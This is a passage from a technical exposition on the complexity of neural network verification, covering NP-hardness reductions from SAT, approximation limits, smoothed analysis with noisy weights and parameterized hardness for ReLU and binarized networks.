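BNN-SAT has no intermediate values to exclude, and for images the threshold layer from the previous section removes them. That layer also prevents an error that Sälzer and Lange found in another hardness proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska. In that proof, every negative number counts as "false", but if a later neuron adds 2, −3 stays negative and −1 becomes positive. In Goyal and Dutta's network, every value passes through a sign function before a clause neuron uses it, so "false" is always exactly −1.

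Their argument that the image problem is in NP also has a gap. Their certificate is a list of +1s and −1s, not an image. In a general BNN, each neuron in the first layer takes many pixels as input, and some patterns of first-layer outputs may not come from any image within the budget. Sälzer and Lange's method for ReLUs closes this gap. The certificate lists the outputs of the first layer, a linear program checks that some image within the budget produces them, and one run of the remaining layers gives the class.

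We can also remove the zero weights from these BNNs. In the hidden layers, identical neurons can cancel each other as before. At the pixels, the agreement neurons from the single-layer construction can force the two copies of each variable to be equal, provided that the last AND neuron also requires every agreement neuron to output +1.

### Finding an example and proving there is none

Searching a neural network for a violation, such as an adversarial example, is NP-complete. Verifying that no violation exists is *co-NP-complete*, meaning that it is in co-NP and every problem in co-NP reduces to it. Researchers often summarize these results by saying that neural network verification is NP-complete, although strictly that describes the search.

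In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) proves this for ReLU networks under the usual definition of robustness, which requires the class to stay the same when each pixel of a given input changes by at most ε. To show that the problem is in co-NP, he uses the same kind of certificate as Sälzer and Lange. The certificate that a network isn't robust consists of a list of active and inactive ReLUs and a wrong class, and a linear program can check whether some allowed input produces both. The argument also works when ε limits the sum of the changes to all pixels. It fails for Euclidean distance because linear constraints can't describe the curved surface of the resulting ball.

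Wurm proves hardness through a chain of reductions, but his main gadget also leads to a direct proof. For a pixel x between 0 and 1, the gadget gives the literal x the value 2·max(0, x − ½) and the literal ¬x the value 2·max(0, ½ − x). At most one of these values is positive. A grey pixel at ½ makes both zero, so it can't help satisfy any clause. The network adds the values of each clause's three literals and caps the sum at 1, which takes two more ReLUs per clause. The score of the first class is the total of these capped sums over all m clauses.

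If the formula is satisfiable, some black-and-white image gives this class a score of m. If it is unsatisfiable, every image leaves at least one clause with three zeros, so the score is at most m − 1. A second class has a constant score of m − ½. An image with ½ everywhere gets the second class, because the first class scores 0. With ε = ½, the attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0 and 1, so an adversarial example exists if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise the network is robust.

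Goyal and Dutta's network gives the same two results for BNNs. Finding a change to the image that alters its class is NP-complete, so proving that no such change exists is co-NP-complete.

If every robust network had a short proof of robustness that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, some robust networks have no such proof, however the verifier is designed.

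### Largest margin and smallest budget

Many attacks solve an optimization problem instead of a yes/no question. Khalil and colleagues maximize the difference in scores, or margin, and others look for the smallest ε at which an adversarial example exists. Both tasks are at least as hard as the yes/no question, because solving either one also answers that question. We can check whether any wrong class has a maximum margin above zero, or whether the smallest ε is within the budget.

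In the other direction, a few yes/no questions are enough to solve the optimization problem. If the last hidden layer of a BNN has 500 neurons, the margin between two class scores is an even number from −1,000 to 1,000, so it has 1,001 possible values. Asking whether the margin can reach the midpoint of the remaining range cuts that range in half, so ten questions are enough to find the maximum, though each may be hard to answer.

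Katz and colleagues suggest the same halving procedure for finding the smallest ε. At one of their test points, Reluplex found an adversarial example for ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 609 seconds to prove that none exists for ε = 0.025. The smallest ε at that point therefore lies between these two values, and further runs could narrow the range.

For maximization, we can also reduce from MAX-SAT directly. In Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer, we multiply each variable's contribution by m. If an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, at distance d from the nearer end, moving it to that end raises its own contribution by m·d. Each clause containing the variable loses at most d, and there are at most m such clauses, so the output doesn't fall. Some input made only of 0s and 1s is therefore optimal, and its output is mn/2 minus the number of violated clauses. For the earlier unsatisfiable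 formula with two variables and four clauses, the maximum is 4 − 1 = 3. An algorithm that quickly found the highest output of any such network would also solve MAX-SAT quickly.

### Tiny perturbations

Some of these proofs let the attacker turn a grey pixel completely black or white, whereas real adversarial perturbations are much smaller and often too small to see. For BNNs, the problem remains hard even when ε is small, and a small change to Goyal and Dutta's threshold layer shows why.

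Suppose every pixel in an image has the value ½, and the first layer has one neuron per pixel with weight +1 and a threshold of ½. Each neuron outputs +1 on the original image, since sign(0) = +1, and −1 if the attacker darkens its pixel by any amount. A budget of 0.001 therefore gives the attacker the same free choice between +1 and −1 for every variable as a budget of ½. The layers above evaluate the formula as before.

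The original image corresponds to setting every variable to true. If that assignment satisfies the formula, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, the network outputs −1 for the original image, and an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The construction also works when pixels are whole numbers and can change by at most 1. If every pixel has the value 128 and the threshold is 127.5, lowering a pixel by 1 changes its neuron's output. A pixel that is already black can't become darker, so its threshold has to be just above its value.

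In these networks, the smallest budget either is as close to zero as we like or doesn't exist, and just deciding which case holds is enough to solve SAT.

A ReLU network is continuous, but it can stretch the permitted range of each pixel. For a pixel with original value ½, the first layer computes (x − ½)/(2ε) + ½, which runs from 0 to 1 as x runs from ½ − ε to ½ + ε. The remaining layers are the network built from Wurm's gadget. For ε = 0.001, the first layer needs a weight of 500. Since this number has only a few digits, the reduction still takes polynomial time.

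A small budget ε can still make a particular network easy to verify. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method by Bastani and colleagues that covers only a neighbourhood of the input small enough that no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The network is linear there, so a single linear program finds the answer. The method has trouble with inputs that put a ReLU exactly on the boundary between active and inactive, and the BNN construction puts every first-layer neuron on such a boundary. So hard networks exist for any ε above zero, but for a given ReLU network and an input that puts no ReLU on its boundary, the problem becomes easy once ε is small enough.

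On that aircraft network, a smaller budget also made verification with Reluplex much faster. At another test point, proving that no adversarial example exists took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for ε = 0.1.

### Networks wired as formulas

Sälzer and Lange write that practical applications easily meet the requirements for NP-hardness. This is true of the structural requirements, because almost any real network has a hidden layer and both positive and negative weights. They conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a useful and non-trivial class of networks for which reachability is always easy. This is reasonable for classes defined by the number of layers or the permitted weight values, since the proofs cover those features directly.

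The weights in the hard networks, however, copy a formula that someone chose for its difficulty. Each clause neuron reads the literals of one clause, and a last neuron or an output constraint checks all the clauses together. In the proof for tiny perturbations, every threshold in the first layer also matches the original image. Training adjusts weights to classify examples correctly, and no trained network is known to have this structure. The proofs don't rule out that a trained network could be hard for some other reason. They also leave open how much of the hardness remains when the wiring is less exact, for instance because the weights contain random noise, or when an approximately correct answer is good enough.

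## Approximate answers and noisy weights: does the hardness survive?

Even though the exact problem is NP-hard, nearly optimal answers might be easy to find, and an attacker may accept one within a few percent of the optimum. The hardness might also disappear with a little noise in the weights, because several of the constructions need sums of exactly zero or an output of exactly n/2, and noise would break these equalities.

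### What a random guess achieves

Suppose each of a formula's m clauses has three literals on three different variables. Only one of the eight ways to set those variables makes the clause false, so a uniformly random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. The average number of satisfied clauses is therefore 7m/8, and some assignment satisfies at least that many. Dana Moshkovitz uses this argument to introduce the subject in her lecture in the tutorial notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010).

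A deterministic algorithm can reach this average. It sets the variables one at a time, choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if coin flips set the remaining variables. For the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) from the previous section, the expectation starts at 3 × 7/8 = 2.625. Both values of x₁ leave it unchanged, so the algorithm can choose true. Setting x₂ to true then raises it to 2.75, while false would lower it to 2.5. Setting x₃ to true raises it to 3, so all three clauses are satisfied.

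An algorithm *approximates* a maximization problem within a factor α if its answer is at least α times the optimum on every input. Since no assignment satisfies more than m clauses, the method above approximates MAX-SAT within 7/8 for formulas of this kind.

### Håstad's theorem

No polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a better constant factor unless P = NP. Håstad (2002), in *Some optimal inapproximability results*, proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to tell two kinds of formula apart:

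- formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause
- formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses

(Here ε is any small positive number, not the perturbation budget.) Complexity theorists call this a *gap problem* because no input formula falls between the two kinds. An algorithm with a factor better than 7/8 + ε would solve it, because on a satisfiable formula it would find an assignment that satisfies more than (7/8 + ε)m clauses, and no such assignment exists for a formula of the second kind. *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024) points out that random guessing is therefore essentially the best approximation algorithm for this problem.

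An ordinary reduction doesn't produce a gap, because an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates only one clause out of a million. The gap comes from the PCP (*probabilistically checkable proofs*) theorem of the early 1990s, which shows that every problem in NP has certificates a checker can test by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct certificate, and if the answer is "no", it rejects any supposed certificate at least half the time. Writing each possible check as a few clauses gives a formula in which, when the answer is "no", every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses.

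At first this fraction was tiny. Håstad lists earlier explicit limits, which correspond to factors of 93/94, 65/66 and 77/80. His own proof lowered the limit to 7/8, the factor that random guessing achieves.

### From clauses to neurons

In the basic layer construction, with its zero weights and biases, the number of neurons on target equals the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, so Håstad's limit applies unchanged. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for such layers can guarantee more than 7/8 + ε of the largest possible number of neurons on target, even if some input puts every neuron on target.

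The construction from stable sets, which also preserves the count, gives a much stronger limit for the same kind of layer. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* reports that the largest clique in a graph with n nodes is NP-hard to approximate even within a factor of n^(1−ε). A clique is a group of nodes in which every two are joined, so swapping edges and non-edges turns it into a stable set. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum, even 1%, for layers with zero weights and large negative biases.

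The strict construction, with weights of ±1 and no biases, does not preserve the gap. Most of its neurons are control neurons, and any valid input satisfies them all. In the earlier example, only 430 of the layer's 90,078 neurons represent clauses, so an input that satisfies the controls but no clauses would still have 99.5% of the neurons on target. In general, clause neurons make up less than 1/(2n + 9) of the layer, so even an approximation within 1% gives no information about a large formula.

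Layers of this strict kind are easier to approximate. If every target is +1 and an input puts fewer than half of the neurons on target, reversing all the input's signs makes every negative sum positive, so more than half are then on target. A fast algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor of at least 1/2 for these layers, but the constructions above don't determine how close to 1 the best guarantee can be.

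Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, extends his earlier gadget to a whole ReLU network with two hidden layers. On any input of 0s and 1s, the network outputs exactly the number of satisfied clauses. On any other input, it outputs at most the number satisfied after rounding each value to 0 or 1. The network's maximum output is therefore the MAX-SAT answer, so the 7/8 limit applies to approximating it.

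This also affects verification. Suppose a second class has the constant score 0.95m, and the formula is either satisfiable or at most 90% satisfiable. In the first case, some input gives the counting class a lead of 0.05m, and in the second, it trails by at least 0.05m on every input. Verification therefore remains NP-hard even if the verifier is allowed to give wrong answers whenever the best margin is close to zero.

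### The smallest perturbation

An approximate answer could also mean a rough value for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's output. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) study this question in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* for the L₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all inputs. If r₀ is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, a certifier outputs a radius r guaranteed to be no larger than r₀, and the approximation ratio is r₀/r. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that tends to zero as n grows.

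The proof starts from *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. A greedy algorithm that always picks the set with the most uncovered elements comes within a factor of about ln n of the smallest possible number, where n is the number of elements, and doing better is NP-hard.

Weng and colleagues give each set an input and start with all inputs at 0. Raising an input to 1 means choosing that set and costs 1 in the L₁ norm. A first layer of gadgets turns each input u into

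t = −max(0, δ − u) + max(0, u − 1 + δ), with δ = 1/d for d sets.

This value is positive only if u is above 1 − δ. For each element, the network computes the largest t among the sets that contain it, then outputs the smallest of these values. ReLUs can compute both operations, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). The output is positive exactly when the inputs above 1 − δ form a cover, so the smallest perturbation has almost the same size as the smallest cover.

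The gadget is needed because sets can be chosen fractionally. With elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, covering every element takes two whole sets, but half of each set would also cover them, for a total of 1.5 instead of 2. The gadget turns ½ into 0, so the network's output stays at 0. Some fractional covers still have a slightly smaller total than whole sets do. Here δ is 1/3, so two inputs just above 2/3 are enough to cover every element, but the difference in totals shrinks to zero as the number of sets grows.

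In the theorem, n is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements to cover. The network also has neurons for the sets and for the maxima and minima. Their number is polynomial in the size of the set-cover problem, so the logarithmic growth still holds, though the constant in front of it may be smaller than the theorem states. The main theorem assumes only P ≠ NP, but a corollary about subexponential algorithms relies on the exponential time hypothesis and would lose its support if the 2026 refutations of that hypothesis are correct.

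If extreme weights are allowed, no useful approximation ratio is possible. The construction starts with Wurm's counting network and a second class whose score is m − ½. Scaling up the inputs lets changes of 2⁻ⁿ set every variable. An extra pixel can raise the first class's score by m, but only when it moves more than halfway from black to white, so an adversarial example always exists. The nearest one is within n/2ⁿ if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ away if it is not. Even an estimate off by a factor of a million would therefore decide SAT. Weng and colleagues' networks avoid such weights, so their limit is weaker but applies to networks closer to ordinary ones.

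These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every network. The same paper presents two fast certifiers, one of which encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines and passes the resulting bounds through the layers. On small networks, the certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact minimum found by Reluplex, and the certifiers ran more than 10,000 times faster. They also handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds. The two- to threefold gap in radius doesn't contradict the theorem, because it isn't guaranteed on other networks.

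### Smoothed analysis

The second hope, that noise removes the hard cases, has a precedent in linear programming. The simplex method had worked well in practice since the late 1940s, although it takes exponential time on some linear programs that researchers had constructed. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explain this contrast by comparing three measures of running time. Let T(x) be the running time on input x.

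| Measure | Definition for inputs of length n |
|---|---|
| Worst case | the maximum of T(x) over all x |
| Average case | the expected value of T(r) for a random input r |
| Smoothed | the maximum over all x of the expected value of T(x + σ‖x‖r), with r random |

In the smoothed measure, an adversary chooses an input, and slight random noise is then added to it. The size of that noise relative to the input is σ. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time by this measure, so a small random change almost always moves an input away from the method's isolated bad cases. Earlier average-case results are of little use for inputs that don't look random. As Roughgarden notes, the smoothed measure approaches the worst case as σ goes to zero.

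Noise makes some NP-hard problems easy too. In the knapsack problem, which asks for the most profitable set of items that fits a weight limit, small random changes to the profits reduce the expected solving time to polynomial. But knapsack is hard only when its numbers are very large, whereas the networks in the hardness proofs need only weights such as 0, ½ and ±1.

### A network with a wide margin

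Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, applies smoothed analysis to neural networks. An adversary designs a ReLU network, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each weight and bias. The noisy values are then rounded and clipped to [−2, 2]. The verifier must decide whether the network's output stays at or below a threshold for all inputs between 0 and 1.

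The network has one hidden layer, with four ReLUs for each three-literal clause. As before, the literal x has the input's value v, and ¬x has the value 1 − v. Three ReLUs compute max(0, q − ½), one for each literal value q, and have output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight −1. For inputs of 0s and 1s, a clause contributes the following amounts to the output.

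| True literals | Three literal ReLUs | Fourth ReLU | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each true clause adds 1/3, however many of its literals are true. If u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false, the best input of 0s and 1s gives (m − u)/3.

Grey inputs cannot produce a larger output than this. For any input, the output is the sum over all clauses of the smaller of L and 1/3, minus V/3, where V is the sum, over every literal in the formula, of the distance from its value to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding every input never lowers this output. A clause that is true after rounding contributes 1/3, and it contributed at most that before. A clause that is false after rounding contributes 0, and before rounding it contributed at most a third of its own three distances,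 which the −V/3 term cancelled. The maximum over all inputs is therefore exactly (m − u)/3.

For the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the previous section, u is 1, so the maximum should be (8 − 1)/3 = 7/3. The input (1, 1, 1) reaches this value because seven clauses contribute 1/3 each and one contributes 0. The input (1, 1, ¾) gives 5/3. With ½ everywhere, the literal ReLUs are all 0 and each fourth ReLU subtracts 1/6, so the output is −4/3. Soltanalian also compared the predicted maximum with the optimum from an integer-programming solver on 18 random formulas, and the two agreed up to rounding error.

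### Why the noise doesn't change the answer

If the proof started from ordinary SAT, noise in the weights would obscure the difference between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. A satisfiable formula gives a maximum of m/3, and an unsatisfiable one may give (m − 1)/3. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of 1/6 on each side, regardless of m, while the number of noisy weights grows with m.

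Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's gap problem with ε = 1/40, in which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The maximum is m/3 = 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second. A threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on each side, which grows as fast as the network.

The next step is to bound how much the noise can change the output. Because the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noisy output weights can't exceed 2, a shift of s in a hidden weight or bias moves the output by at most 2s. For an output weight, the factor is ½ or 2/3 instead of 2. There are at most 14m + 4 parameters, and their factors add up to less than 23m.

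The noise level is σ = 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, so the margin m/60 is about 34.1m in units of σ. The expected total shift is at most 30.7m in the same units, even with generous allowances for rounding. The noise can therefore change the answer only if the total shift exceeds its expected value by about 3.5m, which is unlikely because the total is a sum of many independent shifts. The squares of the factors add up to at most 43m, so a standard inequality for Gaussian noise bounds the probability of a changed answer by exp(−(3.46m)²/(2 × 43m)), which is about e^(−0.14m) and so below e^(−m/8). Making 64 separate copies of the formula ensures that m is at least 64, so the probability is below 0.0004.

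Simulations in the report show why the wide margin matters. They used joined copies of a small network to find the noise level at which the bound on the total shift still guarantees the answer in half of the trials. This level stayed near 0.0011 from one copy to 128 when the margin grew with the number of copies, but it fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one copy carried the difference between the two cases.

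### From a fast verifier to BPP

The class *BPP* contains the yes/no questions that a randomized algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make this probability as small as we like. BPP contains P, and most complexity theorists believe it doesn't contain NP.

Suppose that someone had a sound and complete verifier whose expected running time over the noise was polynomial for every base network. We could then solve Håstad's gap problem, and with it every problem in NP, as follows:

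1. Build the network for the formula and add the noise ourselves.
2. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if it reports that some input exceeds the threshold.

This procedure can fail in three ways. The noise changes the answer with probability below 0.0004. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1/100, by Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its mean with at most that probability). A computer can only approximate Gaussian noise, which adds at most another 1/100 to the failure probability. The total is far below 1/3, so no such verifier exists unless NP lies inside BPP. Assuming that NP does not lie inside BPP is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, since NP could in principle lie inside BPP even if P and NP differ.

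The hardness result doesn't depend on one particular gadget. Soltanalian also sketches a reduction from the maximum-cut problem, which asks for a division of a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. A network with two ReLUs per edge computes the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, and its maximum is the size of the largest cut.

A similar argument works for the basic binarized layer, where the natural noise is a random sign flip. Flipping one weight of a clause neuron negates one literal in its clause. If each non-zero weight flips with probability 1%, about 3% of the clauses change, and each changed clause alters the number of neurons on target by at most one. For a large formula from the same gap problem, the best input almost certainly puts more than 95% of the neurons on target if the original formula was satisfiable, and fewer than 95% otherwise. An exact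 solver whose expected time over the flips is polynomial for every base layer would again put NP inside BPP.

### How far the noise result reaches

The theorem comes from a technical report by a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore and check the proof and to draft the text. Wurm treats the result as established, but that is not a line-by-line review. But the central steps are short enough for a reader to check the gadget and the noise bound by hand.

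The noise is small, about 0.05% of the largest weight, and the proof doesn't cover much larger amounts. In simulations with 128 copies, the answer survived in 99% of cases at σ = 0.042, but at σ = 0.063 the noise systematically shifted the optimum, and adding copies didn't restore reliability.

The noise also affects only existing connections, so each hidden neuron still has at most three inputs. In a fully connected network, each neuron would also receive a little noise from every other input. The bound on the total shift would then grow like m times n instead of m, and the proof would no longer work at a fixed noise level. Real trained layers are usually much more densely connected than these networks.

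Random noise is also different from weights that an opponent controls, which make verification even harder. Wurm proves that if the weights may take any values within narrow ranges, deciding whether some choice of weights and input breaks the specification is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, which linear programming can verify quickly when the weights are fixed.

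In the smoothed model, an adversary still designs the network before noise is added to its weights, and the network encodes a hard formula with a wide gap. Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when the number of inputs is fixed, when few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, or when training produces large margins. The theorem doesn't cover layers whose weights are entirely random, since no adversary designs them.

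## Which features of a network carry the hardness

In the hardness proofs, a longer formula needs a network with more inputs and wider layers, and some constructions also need more layers or weights with more digits. If fixing one of these quantities makes the problem easy, the hardness depends on that quantity. The quantities that matter differ between ReLU networks and BNNs because a ReLU can output a number with many digits, while a sign neuron outputs a single bit.

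### The number of inputs

In a ReLU network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum is zero. The points where this happens form a flat surface of dimension d − 1, which is a line when d = 2. Together, the n surfaces divide the input space into regions. No neuron switches inside a region, so the network is linear there, and a linear program can find the network's highest output in that region. Solving one linear program per region therefore solves the verification problem.

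The maximum number of regions is 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For 500 neurons, it grows with d as follows:

| Inputs | Largest number of regions with 500 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 501 |
| 2 | 125,251 |
| 3 | 20,833,751 |
| 10 | about 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 784 | 2⁵⁰⁰, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

At a million linear programs per second, ten inputs would take about eight million years. The last row is for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With more inputs than neurons, the surfaces can produce every combination of active and inactive neurons.

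For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows like nᵈ. Each further hidden layer can divide every region again, so h hidden layers give at most about n^(hd) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists them all in roughly that time, so verification is in P if d and h are both constant. For MNIST images and five hidden layers, however, the exponent is 5 × 784 = 3,920.

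A better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of n. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where N is the length of the input in bits, f is any function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. Even for a small network with n = 500 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ · n² steps needs 256 million, while one that takes nᵈ steps needs about 10²⁷.

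Some questions about networks do have such algorithms. For example, checking whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output takes time (d + 1)ᵈ multiplied by a polynomial. Whether verification also has such an algorithm was an open problem in 2025, and Froese and colleagues have now shown that it almost certainly doesn't.

### A clique search with few inputs

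The proof starts from a graph in which each node has one of k colours. The task is to find a clique with exactly one node of each colour. Trying all combinations takes about nᵏ steps for n nodes, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

This problem is hard for the class W[1], which plays a role in this theory like that of NP. If a W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable, then so is every problem in W[1], which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. A reduction that carries this hardness over to networks can let the number of inputs depend on k but not on the size of the graph. The usual reductions from SAT don't meet this condition because they use a new input for every variable.

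Froese and colleagues use only one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node. They number the nodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on, a sequence in which no two pairs have the same sum. For a node with number w, three ReLUs compute

max(0, 8(x − w) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − w)) + max(0, 8(x − w) − 1).

This function is a spike that equals 1 at x = w, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 from w, and stays 0 beyond that. Every edge gets a similar spike, twice as wide, which reaches 1 when the two inputs for its colours add up to the sum of its two node numbers. The network outputs the sum of all the spikes.

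Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the green nodes are 4 and 8, and the blue nodes are 13 and 21. Edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13, 4 to 13, and 2 to 8. The input (1, 4, 13) hits three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. The input (2, 8, 13) hits three node spikes but only one edge spike, so the output is 4. The hidden layer has three neurons for each of the six nodes and four edges, 30 in total.

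In general, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique with all k colours, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. This gap holds even when inputs can fall between node numbers. To exceed the lower value, an input must make every node term and every edge term positive. Each of its values must then be within 1/8 of a node number, so the sum of any two is within 1/4 of the sum of their node numbers. Since different pairs of nodes have different whole-number sums, only an edge between those two nodes can make their edge term positive.

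Searching for an output above a threshold is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. A fast verifier would also solve this search problem, so verification isn't fixed-parameter tractable in d unless every problem in W[1] is. With h hidden layers, the search is hard for W[h], a class that contains W[1] and probably grows with each additional layer. The search remains hard when each input must stay within fixed limits, as under a per-pixel budget. Approximating the maximum within any constant factor is also hard. These results hold even for sparse networks, because each hidden neuron in the clique network is connected to at most two inputs.

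(A zonotope, the shape in the paper's title, is what you get by adding line segments together. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer and no biases.)

Froese and colleagues also give a lower bound on the running time. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm for a fixed number of layers runs in time f(d) · N^(o(d)), where o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. Listing the regions is therefore close to the best possible method, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The bound does not rule out an algorithm with n^(d/2) steps, which for 500 neurons and ten inputs would reduce 10²⁷ steps to about 3 × 10¹³.

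If the 2026 refutations of the hypothesis are correct, this lower bound loses its support, although the refutations don't in themselves provide a faster verifier. The W[1]-hardness result still holds, because the reduction from cliques doesn't use the hypothesis.

Neither result gives a running time for 784 inputs, and the hard networks encode graphs rather than images. A trained network may have far fewer regions than the maximum. Froese and colleagues write that it is unclear which natural assumptions would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

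### Counting the patterns of a binarized layer

In a BNN, the later layers depend on the input only through the +1s and −1s that the first hidden layer produces. With r neurons, that layer can produce at most 2ʳ patterns. Checking each pattern takes a linear program and one run of the remaining layers, as in the proof that the problem is in NP, so verification takes at most 2ʳ times a polynomial number of steps. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the width of the first hidden layer, regardless of the number of pixels or the size of the later layers.

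| Neurons in the first hidden layer | Patterns | Time at 1,000 patterns per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 500 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | about 10¹⁴⁰ years |

A layer of a few hundred neurons has a fixed size but too many patterns to check one at a time. Khalil and colleagues' solver finished such layers in seconds, so it must have ruled out enormous groups of patterns at once. At the pixel layer, a small budget also reduces the number of possible patterns, because neurons whose sums are far from zero can't change sign.

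A narrow layer further up doesn't make the problem easy, because even though it has few patterns, determining which of them can occur is itself hard. The network in Goyal and Dutta's NP-completeness proof ends in a single neuron with two possible outputs, and the hard part is determining whether it can output +1.

### A whole assignment in the digits of one number

A BNN with four neurons per layer has at most 16 first-layer patterns, so it is easy to verify at any depth. The same width limit does not make ReLU networks easy to verify. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether any input produces a prescribed output is NP-complete, even for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer.

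The construction stores a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, for example, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits wouldn't work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can't compute a jump. With the digits 1 and 3, valid inputs lie either between ¼ and ½ or from ¾ upwards, so the network's output can rise gradually from 1 to 3 across the gap.

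To read the assignment, the network extracts the first digit, multiplies the number by 4, subtracts the digit and appends it to the end. After n steps, one per variable, it has read every digit and the number is back to its original value. The network repeats this scan for each clause.

A second number p records which clauses are false. Before each scan, the network replaces p with ¾ + p/4, which puts a new 3 in front of its base-4 digits. The first true literal in the clause subtracts ¾, which changes this 3 to 0. The table shows p for the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the earlier sections and the input 7/16.

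| Clause | p before the scan | True literal found? | p after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∨ x₂ | 3/4 | yes | 0 |
| x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 3/4 | yes | 0 |
| ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ | 3/4 | no | 3/4 |
| ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 15/16 | yes | 3/16 |

In base 4, 3/16 is 0.0300, with the last clause's digit first and the 3 marking the violated clause. A further block of layers counts the 3s, so the network's output on a valid input is the number of violated clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the minimum output over all valid inputs is therefore m minus the MAX-SAT answer. Bournez and colleagues use this to apply Håstad's 7/8 limit to networks, showing that for any constant η > 0, it is NP-hard to tell a minimum of 0 from a minimum of at least (1/8 − η)m.

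Three neurons per layer are enough for all of this if only valid inputs count. A real input between 0 and 1 can also contain the digits 0 and 2, which raises the same problem as grey pixels did in the single-layer reduction. The fractal gadget of the title handles such inputs by removing the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise sending the number to 1, where it stays. After n repetitions, the result is 0 only for the 2ⁿ valid inputs. The network stores this result in the fourth neuron until the end, then adds it to the output.

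The gadget in this ideal form has jumps at ¼ and ¾. Bournez and colleagues replace them with steep ramps of width ε (again a small number, not the perturbation budget). The ramps let some invalid inputs through, but each of these is extremely close to a valid code with fewer digits, and another block of layers fills in the missing digits. The later layers can magnify even a tiny deviation, so the ramps have to be very narrow. The proof uses

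ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

With this choice, the network outputs 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ for every input if it isn't. The number of layers grows in proportion to mn.

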